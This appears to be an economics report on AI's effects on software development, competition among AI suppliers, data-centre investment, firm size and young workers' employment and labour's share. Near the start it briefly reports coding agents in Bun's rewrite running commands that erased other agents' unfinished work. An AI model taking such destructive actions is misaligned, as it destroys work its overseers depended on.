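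Integration, or making changes work together, becomes harder as more agents work at once. Early in Bun's rewrite, some agents used commands that set aside or erased other agents' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents between four separate copies of the program. This is a smaller version of the car insurer's problem, where the booking department does not know what the assessors have ordered, and communication solved it in much the same way.

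Deciding what to build is the hardest part to automate, because no test can show whether customers will want a feature. But agents are taking over some of the smaller decisions. Sumner has said that most of Bun's pull requests used to come from people prompting Claude and now come from Claude prompting Claude. An agent can find a crash and decide to fix it, since nearly everyone agrees that a program should not crash. It has much less basis for choosing between two products.

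### A change in work before a change in the industry

The biggest change in software development has been in the work programmers do. On the projects described here, engineers spent their time writing instructions, watching agents and checking results, and wrote little of the code themselves. Some developers turned down METR's second experiment rather than do half their work without AI. But this is a change within an occupation, and there is no comparable evidence yet that software development has shrunk or grown as a share of all jobs.

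The list of leading firms has also started to change. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that produce AI models, which had very little revenue before 2022, now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Software customers have not clearly changed which software they buy and which they build themselves.

These projects also suggest how income could move from labour to capital. When a team spends a year rewriting a program, most of the cost is wages, while GitHub paid $120,000 for AI and about three weeks of Toub's salary, plus his colleagues' time. But if a company would never have hired the team, its workers lose nothing when it pays for AI. In that case, labour's share of income would fall because the company spent more on AI, while the wages it paid and the taxes on them would stay the same.

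## Competition: AI suppliers, established firms and new firms

In October 2026, 44.8% of the American businesses that manage their spending through Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Anthropic and OpenAI still depend on much older companies for nearly all their computing power. A new leader among AI suppliers does not imply a new leader among insurers or retailers, so competition has to be assessed separately for the firms that sell AI and the firms that use it.

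### From chips to applications

Gambacorta and Shreeti, in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, divide AI production into hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, models and applications. When a car insurer's application drafts a letter to a driver, it sends the claim details to a model that an AI developer trained on huge amounts of text. The model probably runs in a cloud company's data centre, on chips that Nvidia probably designed. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Narechania (2025), in *The AI Technology Stack*, names Nvidia, TSMC and ASML among the few firms that dominate chip production.

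Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their AI computing power from hyperscalers and other cloud companies.

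### Why a few suppliers may stay in front

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, however many people later use it. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train, stays competitive for a year, and costs $50 per customer to run. A developer with 10 million customers spends an average of $100 on each, while a developer with 1 million spends $550.

The developer also has to keep paying to train new models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch models by changing one line of text. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. The knowledge a developer carries into its next model lasts longer, losing about 40% to 50% of its value a year. Because models become obsolete quickly,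 newcomers have frequent chances to catch up, but only if they can keep raising money for the next model.

Several companies also own or part-own businesses at more than one stage of AI supply. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and sells applications. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent) in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. These cloud companies can therefore profit when a developer they do not control wins customers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects the risks to competition to grow as chip and cloud suppliers make preferential deals with leading developers.

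Data from customers may be another lasting advantage. Users' corrections can help a developer improve its next model, and a company with few users can't buy an equivalent record. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, thinks the strength of this advantage depends on distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude.

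Copied answers may be less useful for long tasks. If a copy has a probability ε of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If the copy has a 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error is about 10% in a 10-step task and 63% in a 100-step task. The copy may be unable to recover from its mistakes, because it was trained mostly on what the original did when things went well, whereas the original learned during training to recover from its own mistakes. Taboga regards the question as open, and it is not clear so far that rivals have needed copying to stay close.

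Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that concentration is inherent in the technology, because developers improve models mainly by using more computing power and data. This argument fits data centres well but the market for models less well, at least since 2023.

### Close rivals and falling prices

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the index for the language model market fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from just over two equal firms to nearly five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the four largest firms' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%.

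The paper calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", but under the guidelines American regulators adopted in 2023, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The market for models is much more competitive than it was, but it is still an oligopoly.

New rivals continue to enter the market. In October 2026, the share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that newer models from other developers took four-fifths of the revenue share that a leading model lost. They also estimate that the price of a given level of ability falls by about 70% a year. Developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale, so the fall comes mainly from new models that are better at the same price or equally good for less.

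Customers switch models more easily on OpenRouter than elsewhere, because it attracts programmers who want that option. An insurer that has tested one model for months, connected it to its claims records and satisfied its regulator will take longer to switch. Even on OpenRouter, the typical leading model still on sale after a year brought in about as much revenue as before, because the market's roughly twelvefold growth made up for the model's smaller share.

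### Downloadable models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Estimates of how many firms use them vary widely by source. The figures below come from Taboga; Kitson (2026), *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*; Blake (2026), *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*; and Carollo and colleagues. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

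| Where | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, July 2026 | Tokens from all models except the closed ones of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | 77% (36% in January 2025) |
| Vercel, a service for programmers, August 2026 | Tokens from open-weight models | 56% |
| Databricks, a data company with many large customers, November 2026 | Tokens from open-weight models | 30.9% (7.3% in July) |
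| Ramp, first half of 2026 | Businesses that use platforms associated with open models | Under 6% |

Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise". Still, the pattern is plausible, because programmers who buy many tokens have the most to gain from a cheaper model and the skills to install it, while most businesses buy a finished product.

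Open models' share of tokens also overstates their share of revenue. On OpenRouter in mid-2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, open models that processed 70% of all tokens would earn 22% of the revenue. In October 2026, the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI still accounted for 69.5% of the AI spending that Kharazian classified, slightly more than the month before.

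The four American developers' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 64% to 23% in eighteen months, but the number of tokens their closed models processed rose nearly fortyfold.

A downloadable model can restrain prices even if few customers switch to it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) compares this to bargaining with an outside offer. If the insurer could run an open model for $100,000 a year, and switching would cost $50,000, its current supplier couldn't charge much more than $150,000 in the first year for an equally good service. Some customers do switch, such as Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek's models to save several million dollars.

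But a business that downloads a model still needs chips, security and technical support. The Chinese developer Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions within days of releasing its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Taboga expects open-weight models to shift profits to other parts of the supply chain, not eliminate them. Cheap models increase demand for data centres, so competition among developers may strengthen the hyperscalers, a part of the market where ownership is already becoming more concentrated.

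### How much the data-centre boom adds to growth

American companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). That is already a larger share of the economy than investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI-related investment will reach about $1.6 trillion a year by 2031.

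Much of the money goes abroad. GDP counts what a country produces, so when an American company installs a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for imports. Furman assumes that imports make up 75% of the extra spending overall, with a share of about 90% for computers and 10% for construction.

By the third quarter of 2026, this investment was running above its 2015–22 trend by 1.3% of GDP. With three-quarters of it imported, the direct addition to American output is about

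1.3% × 25% ≈ 0.3% of GDP

Furman gets the same result from the Federal Reserve's large economic model, which also allows for higher interest rates and extra spending by people who earn money from the boom. This effect is on the level of GDP and has built up since mid-2024, so it amounts to little more than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Rising share prices, which encourage households to spend, bring the total effect on GDP to about 0.6%.

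Official trade figures also suggest a small contribution. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as was subtracted for imported computers and chips, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) also counts construction and power. It finds a meaningful net contribution from 2025 to early 2026, though the amount varied greatly from quarter to quarter as imports rose and fell.

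Torsten Slok of Apollo estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent U.S. growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). His estimate is hard to reconcile with Furman's lower one unless Slok left most imports unsubtracted. The direct contribution to growth in 2026 is probably a few tenths of a percentage point at most.

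The boom may also have displaced some other investment. Private investment other than data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The boom could have contributed to this fall by raising interest rates, and so the cost of building houses and offices.

### Who would lose if the revenue did not arrive

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres mostly out of profits but now borrow much more. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, and estimates their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

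A hyperscaler can take on an off-balance-sheet commitment by promising to rent a data centre for many years from a separate company that borrows to build it. The debt does not appear in the hyperscaler's accounts, but the hyperscaler still owes the rent if demand for AI is lower than expected. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in *Data Centers* that such arrangements increase borrowing and hide risk while protecting the hyperscalers' credit ratings.

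The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker's sales rise but depend partly on its own money. The Bank is concerned that losses in one part of this network would spread to lenders and investors elsewhere. In January, the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI boom* (2026) had judged the risks to financial stability moderate.

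A collapse in AI shares would probably not cause a recession by itself. In Furman's simulation, an end to both the building boom and the AI stock gains lowers growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. But the simulation leaves out the danger the Bank describes, in which one lender's failure causes others to fail.

A collapse could also leave AI supply more concentrated. Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn large profits from other businesses and could buy data centres or developers that ran out of money. Moonshot and smaller data-centre companies depend much more on continued funding from investors.

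### Why firms exist, and what AI changes

The economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies employ people when they could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that using the market is costly. A buyer has to find suppliers, agree a price, write a contract and check the result. An employer avoids many of these costs by telling an employee what to do, but managing people also costs money and becomes harder as a firm grows. Coase concluded that a firm expands until organising one more piece of work inside it costs as much as buying that work.

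AI could lower both the cost of buying from suppliers and the cost of running a large firm. An agent that compares fifty suppliers, drafts the contract and inspects every delivery makes buying cheaper, which could shrink firms. But agents could also help firms grow by passing information between departments and spotting problems for managers, since this makes a large firm easier to run.

Suppose a car insurer needs someone to assess photographs of damage and someone to handle legal disputes. Assessing photographs in-house costs $40 for the work and $20 for management per claim, while an outside firm charges $34, and finding, contracting with and checking it costs another $30. Legal work costs $60 plus $30 for management in-house, while an outside firm charges $66, with $20 of the same added costs.

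| Total cost per claim | Photographs, in-house | Photographs, outside | Legal work, in-house | Legal work, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | **$60** | $64 | $90 | **$86** |
| AI halves the cost of dealing with suppliers | $60 | **$49** | $90 | **$76** |
| AI halves the cost of management | **$50** | $64 | **$75** | $86 |
| AI halves both | $50 | **$49** | **$75** | $76 |

The cheaper choice for each task is in bold. The insurer outsources the photographs when dealing with suppliers gets cheaper, and brings the legal work in-house when management gets cheaper. When AI halves both costs, the insurer makes both changes and could end up larger or smaller. Coase's theory therefore predicts that the boundaries of firms will move, but it can't predict the direction without measuring both costs.

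Computers seem to have made some firms smaller and others larger. Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues found in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994) that American industries that invested more in information technology later had smaller firms on average. But computers also helped national chains grow. The evidence on AI so far is mixed too. Some multinationals are moving office work into their own centres, while social media companies are buying less human moderation.

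### Growth after AI investment

The best-known evidence on AI and firm size comes from Babina, Fedyk and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024). They used employees' online CVs to measure how many people with AI skills each American public company employed, and compared the companies' growth from 2010 to 2018. Companies whose share of AI-skilled staff rose by one standard deviation more had roughly 20% more growth in sales over the eight years, and nearly as much extra growth in employment.

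Companies that were already successful may simply have hired more AI specialists. To check this, the researchers looked at companies that had long recruited from universities that were strong in AI research before businesses wanted it. When demand rose sharply, these companies found specialists more easily, for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing. They also grew faster.

The growth seems to have come from new products, since companies that invested in AI registered more trademarks and product patents. Their sales per worker did not clearly rise. Most of the extra growth went to companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. This repeats the superstar pattern of the computer era and is a good reason to expect established firms to benefit from AI.

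It may be a poor guide to the late 2020s, though. A company that wanted to use AI in 2015 usually needed its own specialists and a lot of its own data, and big companies had more of both. A ten-person insurer can now rent the same model as a multinational. The insurer may still have worse data and fewer customers, but one of the large firm's main advantages is now much smaller.

### New businesses and very small teams

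If AI makes it easier to start a company, the number of new companies should rise. Applications to start a business in the United States have risen, but the pandemic is a much likelier cause than AI because most of the increase came before ChatGPT was released. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications in 2019 and 5.4 million in 2021, according to the Census Bureau, and the total stayed above 5 million a year through 2024. Most applications never lead to a business with employees. AI could raise or lower the share that do, because a founder who gets more done may hire sooner or may never need to hire.

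A few AI-based companies have earned a lot of revenue with very few employees. Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds apps from written descriptions, said in July 2025 that its subscription revenue had reached a rate of $100 million a year, eight months after launch. It had 45 employees, so that was about $2.2 million a year per employee.

Revenue per worker overstates what such a company produces, because much of the revenue may go to AI suppliers. If a start-up with the same revenue and staff paid $60 million a year for models and computing, its own contribution would be $40 million, or about $0.9 million per worker. That would still be very high, but some of it could reflect pricing power rather than output, as Moggi argues.

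Most famous start-ups are successes, as are most published software rewrites. A better test would be the share of each industry's sales that goes to firms less than five years old.

### Young firms spend the most, large firms adopt most often

Large American firms are about twice as likely to use AI as very small ones. But the heaviest users among Ramp's customers are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so they are probably young. These users, the top 1% by AI spending, spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, about 600 times the median firm's $16.32.

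Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. Ramp's customers include many start-ups, so the share may differ for the country as a whole. The concentration is still a risk for the suppliers, because their revenue depends on a small group of customers that may be spending investors' money.

AI use appears to be spreading beyond engineering. In October, customer-support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. Engineering teams still accounted for 72%.

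New firms are spending on AI far more intensively than established firms, as one would expect if they find it easier to redesign work around AI. However, many of them sell software to other technology companies, and few compete directly with a large insurer, bank or retailer. Until more do, their spending is weak evidence of which firms will lead those industries.

### Which markets have changed

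Among AI suppliers, the first of the five signs, a change in which firms exist and lead, is clear. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had almost no revenue five years ago, lead a large new market, and Nvidia has grown from a maker of graphics chips for games into the industry's main supplier. These new leaders have mostly joined the old ones rather than replaced them, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft own much of the computing power and hold stakes in the developers. The leading model developers could also change again quickly, because each model loses customers so fast.

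There is no comparable change yet among firms that use AI. Evidence from the 2010s suggests that AI favoured large companies, and the start-ups with the highest revenue per worker are mostly in software. Four years is a short time for a newcomer to displace a national insurer, because doing so takes capital, licences and customers' trust as well as good software.

The second sign, a change in what firms do themselves and what they buy, has also appeared mainly among AI suppliers. Few industries have rented anything on the scale that AI developers rent computing power, while most firms that use AI spend too little on it to change what they do in-house. Data centres employ few people for the capital they use, so a growing AI industry could lower labour's share of income even if no other industry changed.

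## Workers: hiring in exposed jobs and labour's share of income

American employers have not cut jobs on a large scale in the occupations most exposed to AI. But since late 2022 they have hired fewer people in their early twenties into those occupations, and workers' share of business income has fallen to its lowest level on record. Economists disagree about how much of either change is due to AI.

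### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow a fixed set of ADP's clients, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Software developers and customer-service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed fifth.

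| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

For every 100 people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If those jobs had grown as fast as less exposed ones, there would have been 110. The shortfall is

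1 − (89 ÷ 110) ≈ 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Reduced hiring explains the gap. Since 2022, young workers in exposed jobs have left or lost those jobs less often, as have other workers. But people stay in the 22–25 age group for only four years, so the number of them in exposed jobs falls quickly when employers hire fewer of them.

The missing jobs are a small part of the labour market. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of jobs in a similar ADP sample, and about 57% of workers that age were in the two most exposed fifths. A 21-point gap in that group's job growth amounts to about 0.9% of all jobs (7.4% × 57% × 21%), too little to stand out in the total for all ages.

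Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this use with data on conversations with Claude. A one-standard-deviation increase in such automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for the youngest workers, and the link weakened steadily with age. Using AI to help with tasks had no such link with young workers' employment.

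One possible reason is that AI is better at knowledge people can write down than at knowledge they gain through practice. A new claims handler knows the policy rules, while one with twenty years' experience also knows which garages inflate their bills. In the ADP data, employment has fallen among young customer-service workers and risen among older ones, even though the customer-support tool of 2020 helped novices most, which could have led employers to hire more of them.

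Base pay has changed little by comparison, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The series is now updated monthly. In *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's commentary on the series, Richardson reports that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, while employment in the least exposed occupations grew 1.1%. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 1.3% across all occupations.

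The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated on 21 October, reports that the decline in employment among young workers in exposed jobs is still deepening. Over a year, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men. In the least exposed fifth, it fell by 3.6% for young women but rose by 1.1% for young men, so something besides AI is probably holding back the hiring of young women.

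### A smaller gap in national data

A firm may stop hiring because its sales are weak. To allow for this, earlier versions of the payroll study compared more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, one age group at a time. If the car insurer froze all recruitment, the freeze would affect both kinds of job equally and so would not change the comparison. This method gave a relative decline of 13% in data up to July 2025 and 16% in data up to September 2025.

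In the 2026 version, the within-firm results still point to a decline, but their precision depends on which firms the sample includes. An improved method of assigning occupations also changed these results more than it changed the simple comparison. The evidence against firm-level causes is therefore weaker than it first seemed.

ADP's clients also tend to be larger than the average American firm. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the ADP sample grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2.2 points and could be due to chance. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration.

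The decline in office industries is therefore fairly well established, but 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole. Some of the young people large firms did not hire may have found similar jobs at smaller firms outside the sample.

### Other reasons for weak junior hiring

Some economists blame remote work for weak junior hiring, because beginners are harder to train from a distance. To separate this effect from that of AI, researchers need jobs that are exposed to only one of them. Bank tellers and receptionists are highly exposed to AI but cannot work from home, while many therapists can work from home and have little exposure to AI. If remote work were the whole explanation, junior hiring of tellers would not have fallen.

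Researchers can use statistical controls to make this kind of comparison across hundreds of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, then compared occupations that were similar in other ways. These estimates use data from firms with records going back to 2018.

| Occupations compared | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
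|---|---|
| All | −17.9 |
| Similar sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Similar amounts of remote work | −15.2 |
| Similar shares of college graduates | −9.1 (borderline) |
| Similar in all three respects | −8.0 (could be chance) |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates discourage building and investment, which reduces hiring. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, so higher rates should have narrowed the hiring gap between more and less exposed jobs. The measure of sensitivity is based on years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect of higher rates on office work.

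Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The fall had roughly reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, but it continued for another 17 points, which over-hiring does not explain. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations hardly changes the result, so the end of the technology industry's hiring boom cannot be the main cause either.

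That check also weakens the tax explanation. From 2022, American companies could no longer fully deduct research spending, including software development, in the year they spent it. A company that earned $1 million and paid its American developers $1 million made no profit, yet it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and owed tax on the other $900,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025. The employment gap has widened since then, although companies may take a while to resume hiring.

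The earliest part of the decline is the hardest to attribute to AI, because few firms were using it then. The Stanford lab notes that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused the earlier falls.

Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, and if so, the smaller estimate is better. But AI is also good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's own effect. AI is probably one cause of weak junior hiring since 2024, but even with these controls, it could account for anything from most of the gap to very little of it.

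### Danish workers and workplaces

A more direct test compares employers that use AI with employers that do not. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this in Denmark, where employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as in the United States. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings and hours, and compared users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

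Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero, and the study can rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. A 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models*, had ruled out effects above 1%. That version also found that users saved an average of 3% of their time and that little of this gain reached their pay. If employers passed on a third of a 3% saving, earnings would rise by 1%, an effect the 2026 study could easily fail to detect. The result therefore rules out large effects on pay, but not the small gain one might expect from early chatbots.

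In Denmark too, early-career employment fell in occupations exposed to AI, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If AI were replacing junior staff, the decline should have been larger where employers encouraged its use.

The comparison has a weakness, because about 40% of workers used chatbots even where employers did nothing to promote them, and employers that promoted them roughly doubled that share. If AI use by everyone at a workplace cut junior hiring by 10%, going from 40% to 80% use would cut it by only about 4%, and the comparison would miss more than half of the effect. Firms may also delay hiring because they expect to use AI later, or because competitors that already use it have taken their customers.

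Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates of workplace effects are precise enough to rule out even modest changes, so these problems probably do not obscure a large effect in 2024. The Danish evidence is the strongest reason to doubt that AI caused the decline in its first two years. The American gap has kept growing since then, but the Danish data end in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, so they cannot show what happened in 2025 and 2026.

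In the Danish data, chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, often into IT support or office work. On average, earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed workers. But people about to change careers may simply have been keener to try chatbots.

Federal Reserve officials and staff take a position between the two studies. Staff economists Carollo and colleagues think that most of the labour market's adjustment to AI is still to come. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (February 2026), Federal Reserve governor Barr cited a New York Fed survey in which far more firms using AI planned to retrain workers than to lay them off or hire fewer. Barr also warned that people who start work in a weak job market can earn less for years afterwards.

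Anthropic (2026) accepts that entry-level employment has grown more slowly in exposed occupations and cites the payroll study and research by its own economists Massenkoff and McCrory. The company benefits if AI seems powerful and also if it seems safe for workers, so it is hard to say which way its judgement might be biased.

### Jobs and layoffs in late 2026

The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Unemployment could fall despite the job losses because the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by about 178,000 that month. It was a million smaller than a year earlier. One month's job count is not very informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported a gain of 165,000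 in October in *The Employment Situation* (2026), but later revised that figure down.

Mass displacement by AI would normally raise unemployment, and there is no sign of such a rise. But the unemployment rate excludes graduates who give up looking for work and return to university. Heather Long, a credit-union economist quoted by Rainey, calls the situation "low hire, low fire". It is especially hard on people who don't have a job yet, whatever the cause.

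Announced layoffs look more dramatic. Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, the most since May, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Insurers announced 5,711 of them, the industry's highest monthly total on record. Employers attributed 20,992 of November's cuts, or 28%, to AI, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, although total announced cuts fell by 41%.

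These figures count the job cuts that companies attributed to AI. A company with falling sales and a new AI system has two reasons to cut jobs, and investors will probably prefer to hear about the AI system. The monthly number also depends on a few large announcements. It almost disappeared between May and October and was back above 20,000 in November, but AI's usefulness at work cannot have fallen and recovered in the same way.

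Some of the cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The totals are small compared with ordinary turnover, since American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month.

The count could also be too low because it omits positions that companies decide not to fill, which account for most of the change in the payroll data. An announcement would be more convincing if it said which tasks AI had taken over, a standard that Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) attributes to Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast. If AI really had replaced 50 claims handlers, the insurer should be settling as many claims as before without rehiring staff or sending the work abroad.

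### How automation lowers the labour share and new tasks restore it

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the standard account of automation and wages in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call displacement. It also lowers costs, so the economy produces more and needs more of the work that people still do. Finally, new tasks can appear that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

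Suppose that an economy spends the same amount on each of 100 tasks. Then

labour share = tasks done by people ÷ all tasks

total wages = labour share × output

| | Tasks done by people | Tasks done by machines | Labour share | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| AI takes over 10 tasks and saves little | 50 | 50 | 50% | 105 | 52.5 |
| AI takes over 10 tasks and saves a lot | 50 | 50 | 50% | 130 | 65 |
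| The same, and people gain 25 new tasks | 75 | 50 | 60% | 130 | 78 |

In this example, the labour share falls from 60% to 50% when AI takes over 10 tasks, however much it saves. Wages fall if AI is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, but rise if it is much cheaper, so automation that saves little may harm workers most. New tasks raise the labour share again, and 25 of them bring it back to 60%.

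Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the displacement of workers by automation and their reinstatement through new tasks roughly balanced in the United States for four decades after 1947, and that displacement has been larger since the late 1980s.

AI has already created some new tasks. Danish workers reported drafting new kinds of content, checking AI's output and writing rules for its use, and some who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks because of AI. Among chatbot users, 85% spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. But workers may not keep these new tasks. Software teams already use one copy of an AI model to check another's work, and checking will do little to support the labour share if machines soon take it over.

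### The US labour share since 2022

Labour's share of nonfarm business output was 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, lower than at any time in 2022. The first official estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was 53.8%, a record low at the time.

The labour share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than prices and output per hour combined:

growth in labour share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in prices − growth in output per hour

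In the year to November 2026, hourly wages rose by 3% and consumer prices by about 3.7%. Output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter. These figures imply that the labour share fell by about 3%, or roughly 1.6 percentage points. The estimate is rough because wages exclude benefits, and consumer prices can rise at a different rate from the prices of what American businesses produce. But it suggests that the share was still falling late in the year.

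AI's productivity gains could account for only part of the fall in labour's share of income. The national statistics are consistent with AI having added 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth from the start of 2024 to mid-2026. If none of that gain went to workers, it would have lowered labour's share by just over 0.1 points at the bottom of the range and about 0.7 points at the top.

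Displacement could have lowered labour's share further without raising productivity much, as in the second row of the table, but only if AI had taken over many tasks. Most businesses still do not use it. Inflation outpacing wages is a simpler explanation for much of the recent fall.

The growth of data centres may add to the decline in labour's share of income. Researchers would need the labour share by industry to measure this effect. If AI use were responsible instead, the share should fall within the industries that adopted AI earliest.

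### Occupations, income and public revenue

Of the five signs, a change in the work people do comes closest to being visible here, but so far it mainly affects who gets a first job. In the ADP sample, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4% while total employment grew by 6%, so the exposed occupations' share of employment fell by only about 2%. But if employers keep hiring fewer beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced staff, and the change will spread to older age groups.

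The split of income between labour and capital has clearly changed since 2022, though AI's part in it is uncertain and probably small. These studies provide little evidence about which firms lead or what they buy from others. The payroll study follows a fixed set of firms, so it leaves out new ones.

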